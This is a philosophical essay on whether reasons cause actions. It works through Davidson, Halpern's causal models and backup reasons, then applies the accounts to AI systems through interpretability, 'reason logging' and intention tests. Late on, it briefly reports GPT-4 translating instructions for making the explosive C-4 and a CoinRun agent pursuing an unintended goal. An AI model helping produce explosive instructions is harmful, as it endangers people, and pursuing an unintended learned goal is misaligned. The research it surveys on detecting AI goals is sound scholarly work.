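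Being able to predict actions from reasons gives the causalist better evidence that reasons aren't just part of a story we tell afterwards. Before any invitation arrived, Mark could have predicted that his partner would accept one from Dublin and hesitate over one from Reading. Capraru argues that if reasons existed only in later interpretations, it would be a mystery why they so often let us predict what people will do. He allows that someone could hold that the operative reason is the one that makes most sense of an action and take no position on whether it is also a cause. But that view would leave the success of these predictions for someone else to explain, and the obvious explanation is that what people want affects what they do.

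## Backup reasons and the meaning of "cause"

If what people want affects what they do, we can try to test whether the e-mail was Alice's reason by asking whether she would have gone to the office without it. Sehon and Fritts both rely on questions of this kind, and many philosophers use similar questions to define causation. But the test can fail when someone has two reasons, which is the case Davidson's challenge is about.

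In each of three versions of Alice's morning, she wants to read her e-mail and to see her assistant, and the e-mail alone would be enough to get her to the office.

- She has no backup reason. Her wish to see her assistant would not have been enough by itself, and she goes only for the e-mail.
- She has a backup reason. She goes only for the e-mail, but if she had not wanted to read it, she would have gone to see her assistant.
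- She has two operative reasons. She goes both to read her e-mail and to see her assistant, and either would have been enough.

The e-mail is an operative reason in all three versions. But "she would not have gone without the e-mail" is true only when she has no backup. The test also doesn't distinguish going for one reason with a backup from going for both, since she would have gone anyway in either case.

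### Eggs and avocados

Fritts considers a case like this because she thinks facts about what people would have done make explanations of their actions true. She imagines buying eggs at a stand because she has a crush on the person who runs it. She is also making omelettes for dinner, and she mistakenly believes the dinner is why she is there. If she had known the person would be away, she would still have gone to get eggs for the omelettes. So her theory seems to imply that the crush was not her reason.

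Fritts replies that if she had gone for both reasons, we should ask what she would have done without either. If the omelettes were only a backup, she would go for them only if her crush were away and the omelettes turned from a candidate reason into an operative one. Fritts thinks that in the possible world most like ours, only the first change happens, so she stays at home.

Capraru accepts this reply but offers a harder case. Every Thursday his supermarket sells avocados at a discount, and he goes there to buy some. He is also running out of Greek yogurt, which would have been reason enough to go, but he never thinks about it. If he had learned that there were no avocados that week, he would have consulted a checklist, as he always does when he isn't sure whether to go shopping. The list would have reminded him about the yogurt, and he would have gone anyway. Here nobody has to add a second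 change, because learning that there were no avocados would have led him to think of the yogurt.

The same seems true of the egg stand. If a shopper normally turns to her next reason when the first one fails, then a world in which she doesn't is less like ours than one in which she does. But Fritts's reply contains a good idea, which is to ask what the shopper would have done if her crush had been away and the omelettes had still played no part. Philosophers who study causation use the same idea to solve a similar problem.

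### A model of Alice's trip

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy had not thrown. Lawyers often ask whether a result would have happened "but for" what someone did, and by this test Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, deals with the case by holding fixed the actual fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so that the bottle survives if we take away Suzy's throw.

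The definition applies to a model made of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. To find out what would have happened in other circumstances, we set a variable to a new value, ignore its own equation, and work out the rest. When Alice has a backup reason, we can use four variables, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

- E: she wants to read her e-mail.
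- A: she wants to see her assistant.
- B: the backup comes into play. B = A and not-E.
- G: she goes to the office. G = E or B.

On the morning of the trip, E and A are both 1, so B is 0 and G is 1.

Halpern revised a definition that he and Judea Pearl first proposed in 2001. In his modified version, a fact or set of facts is a cause of a result if it meets three conditions.

1. The fact and the result both actually occurred.
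2. If we change the fact, while holding some other variables (or none) at the values they *actually* had, the result does not occur.
3. No smaller set of facts meets the first two conditions.

The last condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

If we set E to 0 and hold nothing else fixed, B becomes 1 and Alice still goes. But if we also hold B at its actual value of 0, she stays at home, so her wish to read her e-mail is a cause of her trip. If we set A to 0 instead, E is still 1 and she goes whether or not we hold B at 0, so her wish to see her assistant is not a cause. Removing both wishes would keep her at home, but the last condition excludes the pair because her wish to read her e-mail meets the other conditions by itself.

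Holding variables only at their actual values matters because, if we could set E to 0 while testing A, her wish to see her assistant would make a difference and look like a cause. Earlier versions of the definition allowed such settings and needed a further condition to avoid these results.

The other two versions of Alice's morning are simpler. When she has no backup, G depends on E alone, so the e-mail passes even the "but for" test. When she goes for both reasons and either would have been enough, G = E or A. Removing one wish leaves the other, so neither is a cause by itself. Removing both keeps her at home, so the two wishes together are a cause, and each is *part* of a cause. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. (If she had needed both reasons to get her out of the house, each would have been a cause by itself.)

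But in the model, Alice goes to the office if she has either wish and stays at home if she has neither, whether her assistant is the backup reason, the e-mail is the backup, or she goes for both reasons. So we can't tell these cases apart by asking which wishes would have got her to the office, and only B distinguishes them in the model.

### What the backup variable stands for

If B just means "her wish to see her assistant is operative", then the model assumes what Davidson wanted someone to explain. A causalist has to describe B in another way, perhaps as a process in which her wish to see him leads her to form an intention to go and then steers her towards his desk. B is 0 because this process did not take place, much as Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. But anyone can see where a rock lands, whereas we have to infer the process in Alice from other evidence.

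Non-causalists can interpret B too. B would be 1 for Sehon if Alice directed her trip at seeing her assistant, for Ginet if she intended this trip to satisfy her wish to see him, and for Fritts if the trip were part of training him. On each of these views, B is 0 that morning, and the calculation gives the same result.

A non-causalist can use Halpern's definition of causation without agreeing that the dependence in question is causal. Halpern assumes from the start that the equations describe causal influence, but similar equations can describe other kinds of dependence. Suppose that Alice has two sisters and is an aunt if either of them has a child. If both have children, the definition counts each birth as "part of a cause" of her being an aunt, though neither birth acted on her in any way.

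Andersen defends a similar position in *Causal Modeling and the Efficacy of Action*. She adopts Thompson's view that we explain an action by a larger action it is part of. If we know that someone has started bread dough, we can infer that she will let it rise, because both are stages of baking bread, but starting the dough doesn't cause her to let it rise. Andersen proposes to put these links into causal models "as if they were causal connections", while insisting that they are not.

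Andersen thinks the links between means and ends are stronger than causal connections. A mother who has 23 strawberries can't divide them equally among three children without cutting any, and the explanation is arithmetic rather than a physical obstacle. In Andersen's view, the links between means and ends hold with a similar necessity, because we don't count anything that lacks them as an action. She compares this to putting only one kind of stone in a bag, so that we know what kind is in it without looking.

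But this kind of certainty is compatible with causation. We count a burn as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so we can be certain that the sun caused every case of sunburn. The sun still causes sunburn in the ordinary way. So Andersen gives non-causalists a reason to use causal models, but not a strong reason to think that the links between means and ends are non-causal.

Holding the right things fixed solves the problem of backup reasons, but it doesn't solve the problem of deviant causal chains, which also matters to causalists. Suppose again that the thought of seeing her assistant cheers Alice up and gets her out of bed, though she goes only for the e-mail. Without her wish to see him, she would have stayed in bed, so the wish is a cause of her trip on Halpern's definition, but it isn't her reason for going.

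### Why people so often do what they have reason to do

Capraru defends causalism with an argument about people's behaviour in general rather than about a case like Alice's. Capraru models it on Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least roughly true. Jerry Fodor argued similarly that beliefs and desires are real, because we can predict what people will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Non-causalists agree that they are real, but Capraru asks why people's reasons help us to predict their actions if the reasons don't cause the actions.

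1. Other things being equal, people are more likely to do something if they have a reason to do it.
2. If reasons tend to cause the actions they favour, this is what we should expect.
3. If reasons don't cause actions, it looks like an enormous coincidence.
4. So reasons probably cause actions.

The argument has a predecessor in *Teleological explanation* (1988), which argues that we can't make sense of many generalizations about human behaviour without the claim that reasons are causes.

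Capraru thinks his argument works whatever causation is. If causes produce their effects, as storm clouds produce storms, then causalists can explain why actions regularly follow reasons in the same way that we explain why storms regularly follow storm clouds. If causation is just a reliable correlation of the right kind, then the match between reasons and actions is already most of what it takes for reasons to be causes. But on this second view, causalism doesn't really explain the match and only redescribes it, so the argument is a weaker objection to non-causal accounts.

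Capraru considers several replies that a non-causalist could make. She could accept the match as an unexplained regularity, but he finds this improbable. She could also say that reasons and actions have a common source. Leibniz thought God had arranged for minds and bodies to run in parallel, which Capraru considers needlessly complicated. He admits that a less remote source, such as something cognitive scientists have yet to discover, could explain the match if it caused first the reason and then the action.

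This reply is more promising than he suggests, because Sehon already believes that events in Alice's brain move her legs. If her wishes depend on those same events, it is no coincidence that her legs take her where she wants to go. Similarly, we can predict where a walker's shadow will be from where it was a moment ago, although its earlier position doesn't cause its later one. But if Alice's wish to read her e-mail is like the shadow, it makes no difference to where she goes, which few non-causalists would want to say.

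Someone might say instead that intentions or purposes cause actions, and that people form them in the light of their reasons. Capraru replies that "in the light of" is a metaphor. If it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons still cause actions, by way of intentions. If it doesn't, we need to know why people's intentions so often match their reasons. O'Connor faces this difficulty because he holds that Alice, not her desires, causes her intention. He has to explain why people so regularly cause themselves to have intentions that serve their desires.

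A follower of Wittgenstein would most naturally reply with the logical-connection argument. We wouldn't say that people wanted things if they hardly ever tried to get them, so the match may follow from what it is to want something. Wilson's claim that someone with no objective will not even try to act might be a truth of this kind. But Capraru points to a different fact, that Alice would probably have gone to the library instead if she had had a strong enough reason to. The meaning of "reason" doesn't guarantee this, since people often put off what they have excellent reason to do. In any case, Davidson's reply to the logical-connection argument, that a connection in meaning doesn't exclude causation, applies here too.

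So the argument is strong against Sehon, who denies that reasons cause actions, but it doesn't threaten Wilson, who can accept that they do. Against views like Wilson's, Capraru relies on his objection that it would be a coincidence if causation always accompanied some other selecting relation. He thinks that until someone explains why the two would always occur together, we should conclude that the selecting relation is causation.

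This is less convincing, because two things can reliably go together without being the same thing. Wanting to read her e-mail is just the sort of state that leads Alice to form an intention to read it. So even if the intention selects her reason, we would expect the desire to have helped cause the trip too. Causation and the selecting relation also don't always go together, since the cheering thought of her assistant caused Alice's trip without being her reason. Capraru acknowledges that his formula needs refining to exclude deviant causal chains, but then "causation" alone does not name the selecting relation.

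### Reasons that are not causes

Part of the disagreement may be about what the word "cause" means. In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez (2013) separates the claim that explanations by reasons are causal explanations from the claim that reasons are mental states or events that cause actions. Causalists often make both claims together. Alvarez argues that reasons are not causes but leaves open whether explanations by reasons are causal.

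Suppose a gardener waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. Alvarez holds that the gardener's reason is this fact about water, not her knowledge of it, though she couldn't act on the fact without knowing it. A causalist may answer that the gardener's *believing* this about water explains her action, and that her believing it is a mental state. Alvarez replies that when we explain an action this way, we cite the fact that she believes it, and a fact is not a state or event that causes things. She adapts an example from P.F. Strawson: a man's death occurs at a particular time, but the fact that he died when he did, which may explain why some negotiations broke down, does not occur at any time.

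The causalist could instead claim that a mental state or event connected with the reason causes the action, because it is identical with something in the brain. Alvarez objects that events in the brain cause a person's arm to *rise*, whereas the action is her *raising* it. Raising an arm is causing it to rise, and causing an event can't be the same as the event caused. This shows that neuroscientists who find the causes of a movement have not thereby found the causes of an action. But it doesn't show that actions have no causes, since an insult can cause someone to slam a door, and slamming a door is an action.

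Queloz takes up the question Alvarez leaves open. He agrees that reasons are not causes, since he takes reasons to be what people believe or want. But he thinks explanations that cite reasons are still causal, because of what he calls the Master Argument.

1. An explanation by a reason explains why something happened.
2. Only a causal explanation can explain why something happened.
3. So explanations by reasons are causal.

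Fritts comes close to rejecting the first step. Fritts says that when we ask why someone sneezed, we want to know what brought the sneeze about, but when we ask why someone did something, we may want to know what made it the thing to do. This is true of many conversations. But both of Alice's reasons made going to the office the thing to do, so if her assistant asks which one was her reason for going, he is asking for something more.

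To allow for this conclusion, Queloz distinguishes a narrow and a wide conception of causal explanation. On the narrow conception, a causal explanation must name, or at least point to, the event that caused the result, as in "The ice melted because someone left the freezer door open." On the wide conception, it need only mention a feature of the situation associated with the cause, so "He crashed because he was drunk" qualifies even if nobody knows whether he missed a bend or fell asleep.

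Queloz applies this to the student who pushed Wittgenstein into the river. Suppose Taylor noticed a church steeple and stretched out his arm to point at it. His noticing the steeple was an event, and it caused his arm to move. His belief that Wittgenstein would like the steeple helps to explain why noticing it had this effect. So the explanation is causal, although what Taylor believed about the steeple did not cause anything.

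Other definitions of causal explanation are wider still. Bradford Skow counts an explanation as partly causal if it shows what it would have taken for something else to happen instead. Fritts's explanations do this, since they imply that the shopper would have left without the eggs in certain circumstances. Fritts replies that Davidson and most other causalists use "cause" in a stronger sense, in which a cause produces its effect. This is a fair reply to Skow, but it leaves anyone who uses the weaker sense free to accept much of what she says about actions and still call it causal.

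### Causes as things that make a difference

Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, uses a weaker sense of this kind. Unlike Queloz, he keeps the claim that reasons are causes, but he gives up anomalous monism and its strict laws. He relies on James Woodward's account of causation, on which, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. If we tell a man that his food is poisoned, we change what he believes, and he stops eating. We can see that his belief makes a difference without knowing of any law.

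In Stueber's main example, Peter goes into his garden to count every fallen leaf. This is hard to understand until we learn that he is a biologist who studies how a plague of moths has affected the local trees. We can then imagine doing the same in his place. If someone told him that scientists had already shown that the moths have no effect on the leaves, he would presumably stop counting.

Stueber says that the explanation implies, at a minimum, that Peter would not have acted as he did without these beliefs and desires. This is too strong, because Peter might have had a backup reason, such as winning a bet, and counted the leaves anyway. But Stueber can repair his claim by using Woodward's full account, on which we hold other variables fixed when we intervene, as we held B fixed in Alice's case.

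Deviant causal chains are a more serious problem for Stueber. He requires that we be able to imagine the desire as a reason for acting in the agent's place, and that the agent's movements be skilled and controlled. These conditions exclude the case of Davidson's climber, whose hand opens because he loses his nerve, but not the case of the wish that cheered Alice up. She controlled her movements as she walked to the office, we can easily imagine going there to see an assistant, and without that wish she would have stayed in bed. The wish seems to meet all of Stueber's conditions, although she didn't go to see the assistant.

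### The dispute that remains

Davidson's challenge would still need an answer even if everyone agreed that explanations by reasons are causal in Queloz's wide sense. Sehon might accept that they are, if this required only that Alice's goal be associated with whatever in her brain moved her legs. But when seeing her assistant is only a backup reason, "she went because she wanted to see her assistant" is false, although she did want to see him. On the wide conception, it must be false because this wish was not associated in the relevant way with the event that caused her trip.

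We need to know what makes the other wish the relevant one. We can ignore a drunk driver's hat when explaining a crash, because hats don't generally make people crash. But wanting to see someone often makes people go to an office, so we can't dismiss Alice's wish to see her assistant on the same grounds.

Queloz can say that the e-mail is Alice's reason because it makes the best sense of the whole pattern of her behaviour, and that her wish to read it counts as relevant to the cause because the e-mail is her reason. Davidson would reverse the order and say that the e-mail is her reason because her wish to read it was what moved her to go.

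Usually this makes no practical difference, because the two views pick out the same reason. They could differ on Davidson's example of the man who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Suppose the man has always been kind to Charles, sincerely says he acted from kindness, and would never say or do anything that suggested otherwise, but was moved by his wish to be rid of Charles. On Davidson's view, he killed Charles to get him out of the way, whereas on the view Queloz finds in Wittgenstein, it seems he killed him out of kindness.

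## What each account requires of an AI system

Nobody could look inside the poisoner's head to see which wish moved him. AI systems are easier to examine, because their developers can read every number in them, rerun them on the same input, and change one part to see what difference it makes. But we can't use this evidence to identify a system's reason until we know what would make something its reason, and the accounts disagree about that.

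Suppose an AI assistant manages Nadia's calendar. It runs on a language model, a program that developers trained first to continue text, using a very large number of examples, and then to follow instructions. Nadia has told it that she likes to keep Tuesdays free and prefers large meeting rooms. It moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, when a larger room is available. Either preference alone would have been enough. Someone claims the assistant moved the meeting to free her Tuesday, not to get the larger room.

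This claim goes beyond saying that something explains the move. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons *why* someone acts from the reasons *for which* she acts. If someone misses a lecture because she overslept, oversleeping explains her absence but isn't her reason for staying away. We can always find reasons why a robot behaves as it does in its programming and surroundings, but that doesn't settle whether it has reasons for which it acts.

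If the claim about Nadia's assistant is true, each account requires something different to make it true.

| Account | What has to be true | What is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | States that amount to favouring a free Tuesday, and believing that the move will free it, cause the move in the right way. The matching states about the room do not. | Which states have this content |
| Anscombe | The assistant knows, without observing itself, that it is moving the meeting to free Tuesday. | Whether its words express such knowledge |
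| Wilson, Sehon | It directs the move at freeing Tuesday and not at getting the room. | Whether it has goals at all |
| Ginet | It intends, of this very move, that it satisfy a desire to free Tuesday. | Whether it has intentions, and whether they do anything |
| O'Connor | The assistant itself causes an intention to move the meeting in order to free Tuesday. | What the assistant could add to the computation |
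| Thompson, Fritts | The move is part of clearing Tuesday and not part of finding a larger room. | What makes it part of one task when it serves both |
| Von Wright, Queloz, D'Oro | Freeing Tuesday makes the best sense of the move, given everything else the assistant does. | Which interpretation is best when several fit |

O'Connor's condition is the hardest to meet. A language model's output depends on its input, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the random numbers used to choose among likely words. This seems to leave nothing for the assistant itself to cause. It's also unclear what "the assistant itself" is, since thousands of conversations may use the same weights at once. But O'Connor requires agent causation only for free actions. He could say that an AI system acts for reasons without acting freely, though he would then need another account of what makes those the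 reasons it acts for.

Anscombe's and Ginet's conditions look easier to meet, because assistants of this kind often write a plan before they act. Suppose Nadia's assistant writes "I'll move this meeting to Thursday so that Tuesday stays free". The plan is about this particular move, as Ginet requires. If it also guides what the assistant does next, it resembles Anscombe's shopping list. But a likely explanation that the assistant works out afterwards from a record of its actions is more like the detective's list. If the plan has no influence on the move, it is no better than the intention Sara merely has as she walks past her glasses.

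### Sixteen propositions in one network

Davidson's condition requires one set of states to cause the move while another set plays no part. Ramsey and colleagues, who invented Alice, argued in 1990 that some neural networks contain no such states. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The weight of a connection determines how strongly one unit affects the next, and each unit may also add a number of its own, called a bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network gives the right outputs.

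Their Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded sixteen propositions as strings of ones and zeros, ten of them true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false, such as "Fish have legs". They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right output for some propositions that were not in the training set, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

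No part of Network A stands for "Dogs have fur" alone. Each weight helps encode many propositions, and the network uses many weights to produce each answer. Earlier psychologists had built models of memory in which every proposition had its own labelled node. They could delete one node without changing the rest, or check which nodes were active during a particular search. Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and they could not identify any one of those differences as the belief that fish have eggs.

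They drew a conclusion about people.

1. Common sense takes beliefs to be separate states with content, each of which can help to cause one inference or action and play no part in another.
2. Networks like A and B have no such states.
3. So if human memory works like these networks, people have no states of the kind that common sense takes beliefs to be.
4. In that case there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

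If that were so, it would make no sense to ask whether Inspector Clouseau's belief about the train or his belief about the hotel led him to conclude that the butler was lying. Ramsey and colleagues thought that the argument also applied to desires, so it would make no sense to ask which desire led Alice to go to her office. They claimed only that this would follow if human memory worked this way. The networks would also have to be correct as a theory of the mind, not just of nerve cells. Someone who thinks that beliefs depend on nerve cells as a word processor depends on its chips can accept the networks as a theory of nerve cells and still hold that people have beliefs.

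The last step is the easiest to doubt. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that they don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues mention this case themselves and admit that deciding when a mistaken theory is about nothing at all takes judgement. According to *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary ideas about tables and chairs, but that doesn't mean there are none. Similarly, networks may fail to vindicate our ordinary ideas about beliefs without showing that nobody has any.

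### The step that assumes causalism

The first step of the argument depends on causalism. Ramsey and colleagues support that step by telling the stories of Alice and Clouseau in causal terms, which a non-causalist rejects. In Capraru's terms, the argument needs conceptual causalism, not just essential causalism. Suppose philosophers had inferred that operative reasons are causes only because this seemed the best explanation of cases like Alice's. If psychologists then found that no desire is a separate cause, the natural response would be to look for a different explanation, not to deny that Alice went for the e-mail. The two-reasons case gives little support to conceptual causalism, which leaves a serious gap in the argument.

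Bogdan (2015) also rejects the first step. He denies that common-sense psychology is committed to any definite architecture of the mind. He sees it as a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about people, not as an early scientific theory of what goes on inside them.

A causalist can accept the first step and reject the second. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own pattern of values, and several critics suggested that these patterns are the beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the patterns don't last, as beliefs do. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they seldom think about it.

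Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like the reply that a lasting belief is the network's *disposition* to produce a pattern. This explains how people can have beliefs while asleep. But the same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues answered that we can't say the disposition about the train was active in Clouseau while the one about the hotel was inactive.

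Davidson's theory suggests a way to combine the two proposals. He thought that a lasting desire explains an action only if an event also occurs, such as a driver noticing the turn. So a causalist can treat Clouseau's lasting beliefs as dispositions and look to events to determine which belief he drew his conclusion from. He drew it from his belief about the train if a pattern about the train occurred and helped produce the conclusion, and no pattern about the hotel did. Network A can't provide an example because it takes in one proposition and gives one verdict without making any inferences. A network that works through several steps could have one of these patterns at an intermediate step without the other.

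Non-causalists have a quicker reply, though it has drawbacks. They can say that the "because" in "he thinks the butler is lying because the train is out of service" isn't causal. If they are right, common sense doesn't require separate causes, and the argument's first step fails.

Non-causalists still have to say what makes the train Clouseau's reason. Ginet and O'Connor would appeal to the content of an intention or decision. But if a network can't contain a separate belief about the train, we may doubt that it can contain a separate intention either. Sehon and Queloz are better placed, because they can appeal to what Clouseau does. For example, he might withdraw his accusation if he learned that the train was running after all. But something in him must produce this change of mind, and Capraru will ask why it so reliably fits his reasons if they don't influence it.

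The reply also reduces the value of looking inside a system. Suppose engineers found that information about the larger room had caused the assistant to move the meeting, and information about Tuesday had not. Someone who thinks the assistant's reason is whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour could consistently say that the engineers had learned how the calendar changed, but not why the assistant changed it. But if Nadia no longer cares about large rooms, she needs the engineers' finding to know whether the assistant will keep moving her meetings.

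### Looking for beliefs and goals

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found that such networks store propositions separately in some non-obvious way. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand, have since looked for this kind of storage in much larger networks. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) reviews their methods and asks how far they reveal a system's beliefs and goals.

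In one experiment he describes, Meng and colleagues found that a middle layer of a language model was especially important in making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They adjusted that layer so that the model answered "Rome". The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This looks like a change to a single belief, which didn't seem possible in Network A. But when researchers gave the words "Rome has a tower called" to a model edited in this way, it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower", though someone who believed the tower was in Rome would. The change seems to be something between a new belief and a new habit of finishing a phrase.

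An experiment with the board game Othello comes closer to what a causalist needs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game and found activity in it that represented which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity to represent a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece there. So what the activity represented affected the network's moves in a suitable way.

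Other researchers have studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet with a "sparse auto-encoder", a second network that breaks activity down into simpler features. This second network had 34 million units, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. This also helps the causalist, because although Ramsey and colleagues had pointed out that a network has at most one pattern of activity at a time, one pattern can evidently contain many features that researchers can turn up or down separately.

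If engineers found features for Tuesday and for large rooms in Nadia's assistant, they could weaken each in turn and see whether the assistant still moved the meeting. But a feature for a concept is not itself a belief or a goal. Chalmers describes a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which, we would still need to know whether it was a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Chalmers finds that current methods are better at revealing states like beliefs than states like goals, which are among Davidson's pro-attitudes.

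Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. An entry for a chess program might show the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the move. The goal and judgement together are a primary reason in Davidson's sense, and the move is the action. But a log like this would list *candidate* reasons. For Nadia's assistant, it might list her wish for a free Tuesday, her liking for large rooms and the judgement that Thursday would satisfy both.

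To find the operative reason, we would need what Chalmers calls "reason logging", which links one attitude to a later one whenever the first plays a substantial role in forming the second. This link is a causal selecting relation, and it faces the usual difficulty. Suppose the assistant looked at Thursday only because it was searching for large rooms, but then moved the meeting just to free Tuesday. The preference for large rooms would have played a substantial role without being the reason for the move, much as the thought of seeing her assistant got Alice out of bed.

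Chalmers tries to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds by using "belief" and "desire" in a broad sense, in which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. These states can help us predict what a system will do. He also thinks that a description of a system's algorithm might let us predict its actions perfectly without telling us *why* it performed them. But having a goal in this broad sense is not a sign that a system acts for a reason in the way Alice does, an ability Sehon refused to attribute even to a wasp.

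### Goals that come from training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out, and training strengthens whatever leads to reward. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which the philosopher Fred Dretske considered enough for agency. In Butlin's view, reinforcement learning systems differ because they use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. A chess program may give up a pawn now to help it win later, whereas a program that labels photographs deals with each one separately.

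The case that a system acts for a reason is stronger if it also has a model of its surroundings and uses it to compare the outcomes of different actions. The predicted outcome then helps determine which action it takes, somewhat as Alice's belief that she can read her e-mail at the office helps cause her to go there. Language models are a mixed case because they first learn to predict text, and many then also learn by reinforcement.

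Butlin suggests that an agent's history may be what makes its activity purposeful. Sehon could not accept this as an account of purpose, because he denies that facts about purpose depend on anything more basic. We also can't always tell from a system's training history which of two goals it has. In the video game CoinRun, a player moves from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers trained a system on levels in which the coin was always at the far right. Training rewarded getting the coin and reaching the end of the level equally, so we could describe the system as pursuing either goal.

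*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of intention meant to decide such cases. In its simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy someone else's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to receive the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

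When researchers put the coin directly in front of the CoinRun system, it carried on to the end of the level, even though the coin was as good as guaranteed. Ward and colleagues conclude that the system did not intend to get the coin, or at least that getting it was not a sufficient reason by itself. Another system, trained on levels with the coin in different places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

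The full definition allows for several outcomes at once. Let π be the policy the agent follows, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do, and let π′ be an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

expected value of π ≤ expected value of π′ with Y guaranteed,

and no smaller set would do. "Guaranteed" means that the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have done under π. A further clause restricts the guarantee to particular circumstances. If someone falls asleep with a video app running, for example, the program that recommends videos doesn't intend him to go on "watching", because he would have done so whatever it recommended.

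We can test this definition by assigning numbers to Alice's wishes. Suppose she values reading her e-mail at 3, seeing her assistant at 0.5, and making the trip at -1. Going is then worth 2.5. If she were guaranteed her e-mail at home, staying there would be worth 3, so the definition correctly implies that she intends to read her e-mail but does not intend to see her assistant.

Now suppose that seeing her assistant is worth 2, which would have been enough by itself to get her to the office. Going is worth 4. Staying at home is worth only 3 if her e-mail is guaranteed, and only 2 if a visit from her assistant is guaranteed. Staying is as good as going only if both are guaranteed, so the definition implies that she intends both. But she might be going only for the e-mail, with her wish to see him as a backup reason, and the definition would still imply that she intends both.

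This happens because Ward and colleagues assume an agent that weighs everything it values in every decision, and so never has an inactive backup reason. Alice has one because she can forget about her assistant or not take him into account. Ward and colleagues admit that it is unclear how far language models fit their assumption. A test that also held the backup reason at its actual, inactive state, as in Halpern's treatment of causation, could distinguish the cases, but the tester would have to know what that state was.

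The definition doesn't favour Davidson over Sehon. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The proof links a decision to its results but doesn't show that a desire caused the decision, so Sehon could use the definition to identify an agent's goal.

Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They changed a request so that it described some outcome as already secured, and looked for a change in the answer. In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may also have made clear what the instructions were for,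 or given more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. A change in what someone does reveals her reason only if her other reasons have stayed the same.

### Doubts about whether language models have intentions

These tests assume there is an intention to find. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If they are right, the assistant's plan to "move this meeting to Thursday so that Tuesday stays free" means nothing, and can't express practical knowledge or an intention about the move.

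This would make it very hard for a language model to meet Anscombe's or Ginet's conditions. But one can also use the argument in reverse. Suppose Nadia reads an assistant's message, "your meeting is now on Thursday", turns up on Thursday and finds her colleagues there. If it seems obvious to her that the message had a meaning, she has grounds to doubt one of the two premises. She might think words can get their meaning from the people who normally use them, without any intention on the assistant's part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to a view of this kind. Even if Nadia is right, she has shown only that the message has a meaning, not that the assistant had a reason for sending it.

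Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, notes that people converse for a reason. They ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the other person may know it. This is a pro-attitude and a belief, as Davidson's C1 requires, and we can ask whether anything similar lies behind a language model's replies. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines whether such systems have internal representations and dispositions to act. A causalist account requires a system to have both, with the right connection between them.

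Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss interpretationism, which sets a lower standard. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't have to be conscious, and very simple creatures could meet the standard. Nadia's assistant may well meet it too, since she can predict much of what it does by supposing that it wants to carry out her wishes.

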